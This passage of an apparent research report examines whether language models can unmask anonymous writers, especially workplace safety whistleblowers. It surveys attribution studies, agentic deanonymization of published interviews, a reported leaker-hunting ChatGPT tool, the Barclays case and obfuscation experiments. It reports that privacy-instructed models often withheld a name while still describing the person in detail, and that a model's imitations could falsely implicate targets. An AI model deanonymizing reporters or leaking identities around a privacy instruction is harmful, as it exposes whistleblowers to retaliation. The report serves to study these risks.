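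In the version of their study published in 2025, Adewumi and colleagues add that accuracy rose with how often a book's title appears in Wikipedia, but not with its downloads. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, found a similar pattern when they tested Llama 3 8B, without extra training, on single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels. The model named the author of 33 per cent of the sentences. It identified 88 per cent of those by Dickens but only 1.3 per cent of those by Marie Corelli, a Victorian bestseller few people now read. It was generally better at naming authors with longer Wikipedia pages.

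The novels were probably in these models' training data, and Hicke and Mimno treat the 33 per cent as a sign of memorised text. Their result therefore does not show that a model could recognise the writer of a new 30-word survey comment. The 2026 experiments removed that advantage by using new and private texts, but accuracy still depended on how much the model had learned about the writer. The main changes are that the best models now name many living people who are not famous, and that their stated confidence gives some warning of a bad guess.

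Models also tend to name the same few people when they are wrong. Hicke and Mimno trained several models to choose among 27 novelists and found that they disproportionately misattributed texts to a few "scapegoat" authors. George Gissing was one of the two most frequent scapegoats for every language model they trained. He was among the less famous of the 27, and his vocabulary was among the least distinctive. If an employer trained a model on its staff's messages, the model could similarly keep attributing reports to an employee with an unremarkable style who hadn't written them.

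SFist reports that in Piper's informal test, Claude sometimes wrongly named people from the true author's social circle. Safety researchers read and quote one another, so a model that names people from memory might attribute a little-known employee's report to a better-known colleague.

Someone could even cause such a mistake on purpose. *Frontier models need only one text* describes an experiment in which Opus 5.5 wrote Reddit comments in the style of 565 accounts, given only the username and the name of the forum, and was then asked who had written them. It attributed at least one of two imitations to the target for 45 per cent of the accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that it neither knew nor had identified. The experiment did not test whether the imitations would fool a human reader.

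Models' errors tend to fall on well-known people, which matters most when an employer combines a model's guess with its own logs. Suppose the logs show that six people opened Tuesday's results, and the model, without access to the logs, names one of them. If the model names the true author 10 per cent of the time, and would name this person for only one in 1,000 reports by others, the likelihood ratio is 100. If the six were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this person wrote the report is then 100/105, or 95 per cent, even though the model is usually wrong. But if the person is a prominent researcher whom the model names for 5 per cent of all reports on the subject, the ratio is only 2 and the probability 29 per cent. The employer could not distinguish these cases from the name alone, and would have to test how often the model names that researcher for reports that other people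 wrote.

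## Observed cases of re-identification and attempted unmasking

People trying to find out who wrote real anonymous texts have rarely used style as their main evidence. They have relied more on the facts in the text, records of who had access to those facts, and physical traces such as postage. In two well-known literary cases, a style comparison pointed to the right person, but it took other evidence or a confession to confirm it.

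### Scientists interviewed about their use of AI

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its model Claude asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details, but Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) quotes Tianshi Li, a computer scientist there, as saying she had her first matches within a day.

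Li (2026) outlines the method in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. One model picked out the 24 scientists who had discussed published work. Another searched the web for publications that fitted each project and rated its confidence in each match. It rated a match "very high" for seven interviews, and Li accepted six of these after checking them by hand. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

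The interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output. An answer might mention the method, the main result, how long the work took and who was on the team. Together these details may fit only one paper, even if each alone could fit hundreds. The candidates are then the people on the paper's author list. Some of Li's matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has a single author and so identifies the interviewee. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates, unless the interview also reveals who did which part of the work.

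These matches relied on content. Li found that the interviews and papers shared a lot of technical vocabulary, but jargon reflects the subject more than the writer, and nobody compared the scientists' punctuation or function words with those in other texts.

In several interviews, the identifying details came out only when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. Follow-up questions sent through a hotline's two-way inbox could also draw out such details.

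Two other teams tried to identify scientists from the same interviews. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used a Gemini model with web access and also confirmed the identities of six scientists. Lermen and colleagues ran a web-searching agent, separate from their four-stage matching method, on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the academic profile of the person named. The nine make up 82 per cent of the names the agent gave, 27 per cent of the 33 scientists and 7 per cent of all 125.

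None of these teams could confirm its matches, because the published interviews come with no names to check against. A researcher can check whether a scientist's papers fit the transcript, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the agent chose the scientist for that fit. A co-author or someone else in the same laboratory might fit nearly as well. The teams also kept the names private to protect the participants, so Ko and colleagues could not tell whether their six were the same people as Li's. Lermen and colleagues accept that the accuracy of both their result and Li's "cannot be fully verified". With only 11 names, changing the verdict on one would change the precision by nine percentage points.

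Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on 338 Hacker News users whose identities they knew, after removing direct identifiers. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, which is 67 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision. This result makes the figure for the scientists more believable. But these users had also publicly linked their accounts, so the recall may be too high.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. On the first pass, a model gave a confident answer for 124 interviews, but for 60 of them it had only found Anthropic's own dataset online, and for three it named a business instead of a person. That left 61 people, and another run on the 60 produced 11 more. The researchers repeated the search up to four times for each of these 72 and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 42. They then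 tried a less direct search, without stating that the aim was to identify anyone, and found one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4 per cent of the interviews.

Thirty of the 72 names failed the check, although the model had been confident about each at least once. A manager who asks a chatbot only once would not see these failures. A name that passes may still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

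To measure accuracy, Wen and Li built a test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, then used the facts on those pages to write an invented interview with each person, without names or other direct identifiers. The best five of 15 setups identified the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. The subjects' own writing style could not have helped, because a model had written every interview. Three open-weight models identified between 15 and 28 per cent without searching the web, so they must have used facts about those people from their training data.

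For the six strongest setups with web search, answers the model marked as high confidence were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time. Wen and Li warn against applying their figures to the general population, because everyone in the test had chosen to publicise themselves.

The researchers also instructed the models to protect privacy, and accuracy on a sample of the interviews fell from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it, and 58 per cent of the answers without a name still described the person in detail. A chatbot that withholds the name of a report's author might still give a compliance officer the author's job, employer and speciality.

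These methods need public material to match against, and a web search would find little about a test the company has kept private. The contractor's red-team finding could become easier to trace if the contractor later publishes a paper on the same technique. Li makes the same point about the scientists, some of whom described work that was not yet published.

Li told Anthropic about the matches the day after the release, and proposed withdrawing the interviews and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the script for the general workforce interviews included the line "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which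 many would take as a promise of anonymity. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules.

### Defendants in Swiss court decisions

An earlier study of court rulings found far less risk. Swiss courts remove the names of the people involved before they publish a decision. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether language models could restore those names in 7,673 rulings that the Federal Supreme Court issued in 2019. The court, which knows who the people are, checked the plausible guesses and found that the models had identified one person.

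Judges write the rulings, so the writing style contains no clue to the defendant's identity, and a model has to connect the facts of the case with something it has learned elsewhere. Only two models identified anyone, and both were small models trained on legal text. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study, but the researchers gave it only the 50 rulings on which other models had made the most reasonable guesses. It kept answering that the text did not name the person.

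The models did much better with the right news reports. The researchers had linked seven rulings to press coverage by hand, using details such as the case number or the length of the sentence. No model could name any of the seven people without help. When a search program supplied passages from a collection of about 1,700 articles, GPT-4 gave at least part of the right name for five of the seven, and the full name for one. Neither GPT-4 nor the older GPT-3.5 solved the two cases that the researchers had found easiest.

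Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases "for now", and warned that it would grow as models gained search tools. They first posted the study in August 2023, more than three years and several generations of models ago. Li's agent could search the open web, which none of the models in the study could do. The finding of one person in 7,673 is therefore poor reassurance today, even for court rulings. The result with news articles is more relevant today, because the models succeeded when given the facts to match.

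### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

An employer can give a model facts that no outsider has. In February 2026, Palazzolo's *Source*, published in The Information, reported that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to find leakers. According to The Decoder's summary of that article, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the tool can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. When a news story about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff enter its text into the tool, which lists files and channels that contain the published information and the people who had access to them.

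The story rests on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

According to this account, the tool relies on content and access records. Writing style would be of little help because a journalist wrote the story, which contains at most a few quotations in the leaker's own words.

Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI has used the tool on anonymous safety reports, though doing so would be technically easy. A hotline report is a better input than a news story because it usually contains more internal detail and all of the writer's own prose. If security staff entered the engineer's report, the tool could presumably find the folder with Tuesday's results and list the six people who had opened it.

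### The Barclays letters

The best-documented attempt by an employer to unmask an anonymous writer took place at Barclays, the British bank, and used neither a language model nor any analysis of the text. In June 2016 a Barclays board member received a letter from someone who signed as "John Q. Public" and claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The letter raised concerns about a senior executive the bank had recently hired, and about the part played by Jes Staley, the chief executive. A few days later an office in New York received a letter with similar concerns, apparently from a group of employees.

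The *Final Notice* (2018) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reports that Staley asked the bank's security department on 28 June to find out who had written the shareholder letter. Senior colleagues advised him against it the next day, and he stopped. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the allegations about the bank's hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. Staley wrongly took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the letter as whistleblowing. Three days later, without informing compliance, he told the security department that he had clearance to go ahead.

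The security department tried to identify the letter's author from the envelope, which it sent to a Barclays employee in the United States. The employee's contacts supplied the date, time, place and price of the postage. Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, reports that Barclays got help from a US postal inspector by describing the letter as a threat to the bank and possibly criminal. The security department then tried and failed to get video of the person buying the postage, and told Staley on 3 August that it could not identify the author.

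The search therefore used physical metadata. The security department had asked for the letter but never received a copy, so it could not compare writing styles. Staley had the text and thought the writer was someone he had worked with at a previous employer. The FCA found that he had failed to appreciate the real risk that Barclays employees had written both letters.

A security department with both letters could now use a language model to assess whether the same person wrote them, and then to compare them with staff email. The email comparison would be less reliable because people write formal letters and everyday email differently, but it would cost very little and require no help from a postal inspector or anyone else who might question the bank's reasons.

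The regulators penalised the attempt even though it failed. The FCA fined Staley £321,200, after a 30 per cent discount for settling early. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority also fined him, and the Bank put the combined total at £642,430. Both regulators found that Staley had acted without due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity. Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus, according to Hamblin. Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018) reports that New York's financial regulator fined the bank itself $15 million in December 2018.

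Barclays' policy at the time allowed the bank to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if its investigators found that the allegations were false and malicious. An employee's anonymity therefore depended partly on the bank's own judgement of the complaint.

### Robert Galbraith

Style analysis helped expose J. K. Rowling as the writer of *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a 2013 detective novel by "Robert Galbraith". The *Sunday Times* had received an anonymous tip on Twitter that Rowling wrote it, and asked Patrick Juola to test the idea. Juola, who did one of the analyses, explains the case in *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, a guest post on a linguistics blog.

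Juola compared *The Cuckoo's Calling* with one novel each by Rowling and three other British crime writers, Val McDermid, P. D. James and Ruth Rendell. He divided the book into 11 sections, each far longer than the engineer's 600-word report, and measured which novel each section most resembled. The table shows how many sections were closest to each writer's novel.

| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
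|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Runs of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Rowling was the closest match in only half of the 44 comparisons, and McDermid was clearly a closer match on runs of characters. But only Rowling came first or second on all four features. Juola reasoned that a random author would have an even chance of being in the top two on each feature, and so a one in 16 chance of doing so on all four.

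If Rowling were certain to pass all four tests, the match would have a likelihood ratio of 16. Suppose the tip and the other clues, such as Rowling and Galbraith sharing an agent and an editor, had already put the probability that she was the author at 50 per cent. The match would then raise it to 94 per cent. If the newspaper had instead started with 1,000 equally likely novelists, the same match would raise Rowling's probability to only about 2 per cent. Even the ratio of 16 is probably too high, because the four features overlap.

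Juola called the result suggestive but said it proved nothing. The newspaper asked Rowling's agent about it, and she confirmed it within a day. A reader commented under the post that the tip came from Rowling's law firm, where a partner had told his wife's best friend, who tweeted it. When another reader suggested analysing the tweet's style, Juola answered that tweets contain too little text.

A month later, in Scientific American's *How a Computer Program Helped Show J.K. Rowling write A Cuckoo's Calling*, Juola considered what the case meant for whistleblowers. He thought they were safe for the moment, because no one could check every possible author and an investigator still needed an informant or detective work to suggest a name. Investigators no longer need either to get a name for people whom a model can name from memory.

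### Primary Colors and the 2018 newspaper essay

In 1996 an anonymous novel, *Primary Colors*, satirised Bill Clinton's first presidential campaign. *New York* magazine hired Don Foster, an English professor, to find the author. Smithsonian Magazine's *Don Foster Has a Way With Words* recounts that Foster used a computer to compare the phrasing and word choices of 35 possible authors, and concluded that the author was Joe Klein, a *Newsweek* columnist. Foster was right, but Klein denied writing the novel, and the style match was not strong enough to settle who wrote it.

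Handwriting linked the columnist Joe Klein to a novel he had published anonymously. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Novel by 'Anonymous' Tied to Columnist*, a second-hand bookseller offered for sale an early manuscript with handwritten changes. The *Washington Post* obtained a sample of Klein's handwriting and hired a document examiner, who found it consistent throughout with the writing on the manuscript. Klein then stopped denying that he was the author and admitted it on 17 July, according to the encyclopedia entry *Klein, Joseph 1946- (Joe Klein)*.

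Klein had been under suspicion since the first press stories about the book, so Foster's analysis strengthened an existing theory rather than identifying an unknown writer. Foster's method also led to mistakes. He had earlier attributed a funeral elegy of 1612 to Shakespeare, and in 2002 he accepted that the playwright John Ford had probably written it.

Readers did worse at identifying who wrote an essay that the *New York Times* published in September 2018, in which an unnamed senior official criticised President Trump from inside the administration. The search drew enough attention that public radio interviewed Klein about hiding his own authorship (WVTF, *'Primary Colors' Author Joe Klein On Anonymous Op-Ed*, 2018). Many people pointed to the unusual word "lodestar", which Vice President Mike Pence had often used in speeches, but Pence's office denied that he wrote the essay. In October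 2020 Miles Taylor, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, announced that he had written it.

The guess about Pence shows how a rare word can mislead. Anyone could look up a vice president's speeches, but few people had anything by Taylor to compare with the essay. People were therefore more likely to suspect officials with a long public record, much as language models name a well-known person instead of an obscure one. A writer who wanted to cast suspicion on Pence could also have chosen the word on purpose. The newspaper knew who the author was and kept the name confidential, so the essay was anonymous only to its readers.

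### Why few workplace cases would become public

In these cases, style analysis never exposed someone who had reported a safety problem at work. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because an employer who identified a reporter this way would have good reason to keep quiet. Retaliation is often illegal, and the employer can give another reason for a poor review or a redundancy.

The Barclays case became public because the board found out in early 2017 and reported it to the regulators. Staley's search had involved the security department, colleagues in another country and a postal inspector, any of whom could have revealed it. A manager who pastes a report into a chatbot involves nobody else, so the attempt may go undiscovered unless someone later examines the manager's chat history.

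Someone who loses a promotion after making an anonymous report could suspect that a colleague talked, that the hotline leaked or that the facts in the report gave them away, but would have no way to tell whether a model had recognised their writing style. Style would also rarely be the only evidence. If a model's guess led an employer to check one engineer's access logs, the employer could later cite only the logs, which are easier to defend and do not show how the search began. An employee whom a model wrongly named would also struggle to find out why their manager had stopped trusting them.

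Regulators could learn of more attempts to identify anonymous whistleblowers by requiring firms to report them. After the Staley case, Barclays had to report any such attempt to regulators every year until the end of 2020. The Bank of England called the requirements the first of their kind for a regulated firm. They applied only to Barclays, and the reports were not made public.

Public cases tend to involve famous people and correct guesses, because a newspaper can name Rowling as the author once she confirms it. A wrong guess about an unknown employee would probably never make the news. The success of the Galbraith and *Primary Colors* analyses is therefore weak evidence of how often such methods would be right inside a company.

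## Survey evidence on how much reporting depends on anonymity

Staff may stop using an anonymous channel if they believe a language model could recognise their writing, even if nobody tries it. About half of all reports at a typical company are anonymous, so many could be lost, depending on what those writers would do instead. Some would sign their reports, some would go to a manager or a journalist, and some would say nothing. Hotline records can't show how many would say nothing, because they cover only people who reported, but experiments with staff surveys give a partial answer.

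### The share of reports without a name

The largest datasets belong to companies that sell reporting systems and gain from showing that these systems work. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55 per cent of reports were anonymous, and the middle 80 per cent of organisations ranged from 12 to 84 per cent. Safecall (2026), another vendor, reports that 56 per cent of its cases were anonymous.

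Official figures from Australia are similar. The country's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed companies, and the 134 that answered had received 8,095 disclosures in a year. On average, more than half of the disclosures that qualified for legal protection were anonymous.

NAVEX's 55 per cent is the anonymous share at a typical organisation. The share of all reports is only about 28 per cent when NAVEX's figures for each type of complaint are weighted by how common that type is. Large organisations, which receive more reports, tend to have lower shares. The median share also varies by channel, at 71 per cent for web forms, 50 per cent for telephone hotlines and 3 per cent for other routes, which are mostly conversations in person.

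NAVEX suggests that a low share of anonymous reports may mean staff trust the organisation not to retaliate. The Australian figures fit this reading. Companies where at most a quarter of disclosures were anonymous had a median of 0.75 disclosures per 100 employees, compared with 0.49 where more than three-quarters were. But these groups contain only nine and 12 companies, and a high share could equally mean that staff trust the anonymous channel. A company whose anonymous share falls can't tell from that number alone whether its staff have become more willing to give their names or have lost trust in the hotline.

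### How often investigators confirm anonymous reports

At NAVEX's median organisation, investigators at least partly substantiated 50 per cent of named reports and 34 per cent of anonymous ones. These rates exclude cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters return to the system after filing, so their reports probably end that way more often, and the true gap may be wider.

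Some of the gap comes from what people report anonymously. The table shows pooled figures from NAVEX for seven of its 24 types of complaint.

| Type of report | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy and protection | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |
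| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |

People tend to sign reports about physical dangers, which an investigator can often check against records or equipment. They more often leave their names off complaints about how someone treated them, where the only evidence may be two conflicting accounts. If the type of complaint were all that mattered, NAVEX's figures would imply substantiation rates of roughly 53 per cent for named reports and 49 per cent for anonymous ones. The actual gap is 16 points rather than about four, so most of it must have other causes. People with strong evidence may be more willing to sign, and investigators may find a named reporter easier to question or believe.

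However, anonymity isn't always associated with weaker reports. Web reports are anonymous more often than telephone reports, yet investigators substantiate 39 per cent of web reports and 33 per cent of telephone reports.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how many confirmed problems a company could miss without anonymous reports. If 55 of 100 reports are anonymous and investigators confirm 34 per cent of those and 50 per cent of the rest, anonymous reports account for 19 of 41 confirmed problems, or nearly half. If 28 per cent of reports are anonymous, which is the pooled share, they account for about a fifth. A company would miss all of these problems only if every anonymous reporter stopped reporting. The estimate also assumes that every report contains enough information to reach a finding, and it gives a rude manager the same weight as an unsafe product.

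AI developers publish no comparable figures for their hotlines. The engineer's incident report probably resembles a product safety report more than a complaint about rudeness. In other industries, most people sign such safety reports, but an engineer at an AI company may have more to lose by signing.

### What the retaliation figures measure

Only 1.2 per cent of the reports in NAVEX's data allege retaliation. In Australia, about 3 per cent of disclosures that qualified for protection raised concerns about the mistreatment of a whistleblower, and 24 of the 134 companies had received at least one such disclosure.

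Both figures count only retaliation complaints that reporters made to the same employer, so they don't measure the share of reporters who suffer retaliation. Someone the company has already punished may prefer to see a lawyer or leave. NAVEX itself warns that a low number of retaliation reports does not necessarily mean a low risk.

Investigators substantiated 16 per cent of the retaliation reports in NAVEX's data, compared with a median of 44 per cent for reports in general. Many of the allegations may have been mistaken. Retaliation is also hard to prove, especially for someone who reported anonymously, who would have to admit writing the report and then show that the manager knew they had written it.

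### Experiments that vary how well a survey protects its respondents

Researchers can test whether protection affects candour by randomly giving some employees more protection than others. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) did this in a telephone survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Interviewers asked workers whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

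Some workers got a protection called hard garbling. The survey system records every "yes" as "yes" but also turns a fifth of the "no" answers into "yes". A worker who reports harassment can therefore always blame the system for the answer. If r is the share of workers who really answer "yes", then:

recorded share = r + 0.2 × (1 − r)

Nobody reading the records can tell which answers are real, but the researchers can calculate r because they know the rate of switching. In the groups with garbling, an estimated 5.7 per cent of workers reported physical harassment. By the formula, the system would record "yes" for about 24.6 per cent. A manager who saw a worker's recorded "yes" and concluded that this worker had reported harassment would have only a 23 per cent chance (5.7/24.6) of being right.

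Other workers got a simpler protection, in which the interviewer did not ask which team they were on or who supervised them. The next table shows each measure's effect, in percentage points, on the share of workers who reported harassment.

| Type of harassment | Reported without extra protection | Change with garbling | Change without team questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 | +1.0 |
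| Physical | 1.5% | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| Sexual | 1.8% | +4.8 | +0.5 |

Garbling nearly quadrupled reports of physical and sexual harassment. Leaving out the team questions had no clear effect, but the estimates are imprecise. For physical harassment, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about six, so a substantial benefit is still possible.

The workers may also have doubted that leaving out their team made them anonymous, because the interviewers were calling them on numbers that the company's human resources department had supplied. An employee might similarly doubt that a comment box is anonymous, even if it asks for no name, if they think their writing would identify them.

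Workers were told that garbling made it safe to report an issue, and this reassurance could itself have produced some of the increase. Boudreau and colleagues checked whether confusion explained the increase. Just under 9 per cent of the workers with garbling got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as "no", reporting still rose by 3.6 to 3.8 points. They had no independent record of the harassment, so they could not check whether the extra reports were true.

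An older method, randomised response, relies on employees to do the switching themselves. For example, anyone who rolls a one or a two may be told to answer "yes". A nervous employee can say "no" anyway, and if enough people do so, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* predicts from theory that this method will work no better than asking directly, and that hard garbling will reveal more information. Its laboratory experiments supported the second prediction, with some qualifications.

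Garbling could protect the tick-box answers in an AI company's staff survey, but there is no equivalent method for the comment about launch reviews or the incident report. The study is still relevant to both, because it shows that some people who stay silent under ordinary questioning will speak up when nobody can attribute the answer to them. It is uncertain how many AI researchers would do so, since their jobs, legal protections and prospects are very different from those of garment workers.

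*Effects of Personalized Versus Generic Implementation of an Intra-Organizational Online Survey* (Mueller, Straatmann and colleagues, 2014) reports another workplace experiment, with 815 employees. One group received a personal invitation and a password, and the other received a general invitation and needed no password. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people took part or in their answers to closed or open questions.

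This is reassuring for companies that send out personal links, but it is weak evidence of what happens when employees stop trusting a survey. The passwords made no substantial difference to how anonymous the employees felt, so the experiment did not compare people who trusted the survey with people who didn't. Employees may not have noticed that a password could identify them, or may have trusted the company not to use it that way. They might be less likely to overlook news that chatbots can recognise a person's writing.

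### Surveys of AI company staff

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity.

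The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the 82 per cent includes people who doubted a sales claim or a test score. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than safety staff at the largest developers. Without knowing how many people responded and how the agency found them, we can't generalize the percentage to the industry. If people took part because the subject had affected them, the percentage would be too high. Someone who stays silent in a meeting, where everybody can see who is speaking, might still use an anonymous hotline.

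AIWI, which runs the Third Opinion advice service, is conducting a survey aimed more directly at these developers. It invites staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions on topics including barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people can use. AIWI worked on the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions, and plans to publish a report on the findings.

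Those findings will also depend on who volunteers. AIWI campaigns for whistleblower protection, so its survey may attract people who have had trouble raising a concern, while the most frightened people may avoid any survey on the subject. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, which protects them but could make it hard to compare companies.

AIWI also has to keep out impostors without learning who its respondents are. It asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. On the same page, it promises "no metadata collection". The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a cautious engineer could reasonably hesitate to take part.

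Some companies may not welcome such research. AIWI told Transformer that an AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). The University of Manchester reports that its researchers found that workplace culture kept AI engineers from acting on ethical risks they recognised, and that they plan a larger survey to test this.

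Recent dismissals may also discourage staff from signing their names. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three dispute this, and one says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) treat the case as a warning about self-regulation. They help whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. None of the three researchers had been trying to stay anonymous, so the case is evidence about the risks of being known to disagree, not about whether the hotline is safe.

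There is some evidence of what AI company staff do as well as what they say. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns through journalists without being named in public. So some insiders will speak if the public doesn't learn who they are. But the journalists may well have known their identities, and nobody can count the insiders who considered speaking but decided not to.

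### Writing style as a reason for silence

It is unclear whether any survey has asked employees if they fear that their writing style could identify them. AIWI's list of topics does not mention this fear. The experiments in Bangladesh and by Mueller and colleagues changed how a survey recorded answers, what it asked about teams and how people logged in, so they can't separate the fear of being recognised by writing style from the fear of a leak or a traceable link.

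An employee with that fear could still report but write less, leave out the details that make a report useful, or have a chatbot rewrite it. A survey that asked only whether people would still report would miss these changes. Stated intentions are also a weak guide to what someone will do after discovering a real hazard. A better test would truthfully tell a random subset of respondents that language models can sometimes identify writers, and then compare them with the other respondents on how many fill in the comment box, how much they write and how specific they are.

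## Experiments on rewriting a text to hide its author

An employee who fears being identified by their writing style can rewrite the report to disguise that style, or have a language model do it. This is called obfuscation. In most experiments, it reduces how often authors are identified, sometimes only slightly and sometimes by more than two-thirds. An investigator can usually still do better than guessing, and the rewritten report keeps most of the facts.

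### Disguise by hand and by machine translation

In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) asked people to try to fool the stylometric methods of the time. The participants supplied samples of their normal writing, then described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style and described their day while imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. They were not professional writers, did not know how stylometry worked and spent little time on the task. Even so, when they hid their style, the methods were roughly as accurate as random guessing, and their imitations succeeded up to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the method.

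The researchers also had software translate ordinary passages into another language and back, but this did not disguise the author effectively. Translation is meant to keep each sentence's meaning and order, so much of the writer's structure probably survived. Today's translation software rephrases more freely, so the paraphrasing results below are a better guide to how well it might hide an author.

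In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012), the same three researchers found that some features of a text change when people hide their style. A program that looked for these changes separated disguised from ordinary passages with an F1 score of 96.6 per cent. The disguised passages were all on set subjects, which may have made the task easier. An investigator who detects a disguise still doesn't know who the author is, but knows to distrust the style and concentrate on the facts.

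Dilworth (2026), in *StegoStylo*, tried inserting invisible characters into words so that a program counting those words would miss them. The evidence for this is weak, because Dilworth measured how many words to alter on a single nine-word sentence. Anyone can also delete the invisible characters before analysing a text. Dilworth tested a broader tool, which combines invisible characters with translation, imitation and paraphrasing, on a passage by the writer Eric Hughes. The checking program did not identify Hughes as the author of the altered passage, but it had already ranked someone else above him for the original.

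### Asking a model to paraphrase

The simplest modern method is to have a language model reword the text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this defence in *Frontier models need only one text*, which also measured how often models name an author without any reference texts. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to make the style less identifiable but keep the content and meaning. Then they asked Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 to name the author of each rewritten text. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author, averaged over the two rewrites.

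| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers on computational linguistics | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Rewriting cut accuracy on private reviews by more than 60 per cent, but cut Opus 5.5's accuracy on papers by less than 10 per cent. A likely reason is that papers contain far more content cues, such as their methods, data and discussion of earlier work, which remain after rewriting. Naming any one of a paper's authors also counted as a success. The private reviews are shorter and came from only six people, so the large drop may partly reflect how those six write.

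Rewriting did the least to hide well-known writers. Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the writers of 34 of the stories. It named the right writer for 32 of these stories before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards.

The rewriting test did not include Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the original texts, so the figures for rewritten texts probably understate how often an investigator using that model could identify the author.

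The engineer's incident report resembles a review in length and frankness, but it describes particular events, as a paper describes particular experiments. If the engineer has published little, an outsider with a chatbot is unlikely to identify them even without paraphrasing, so paraphrasing makes little difference. Paraphrasing could matter more for a safety researcher with a long public record, although that researcher is also the most likely to remain identifiable afterwards.

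### Rewriting aimed at a writer's habits

A plain paraphrase may leave a writer's most distinctive habits untouched, because the model does not know which ones they are. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, gave the model that information. Their method has two steps:

1. **Profile.** A language model reads five samples of the author's writing and describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation.
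2. **Rewrite.** The model rewrites the text, using this profile as a list of habits to suppress while keeping the meaning.

A profile of the engineer's writing might mention long sentences with many commas and the phrase "as far as I can tell". The model would then split the sentences and drop the phrase.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on posts by ten bloggers and on Google reviews by nine people. They trained a classifier on each group's original writing and measured how well it identified each rewritten text's author. The results below are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing among ten equally frequent authors would score about 10.

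| Version of the text | Ten bloggers | Nine reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 77 |
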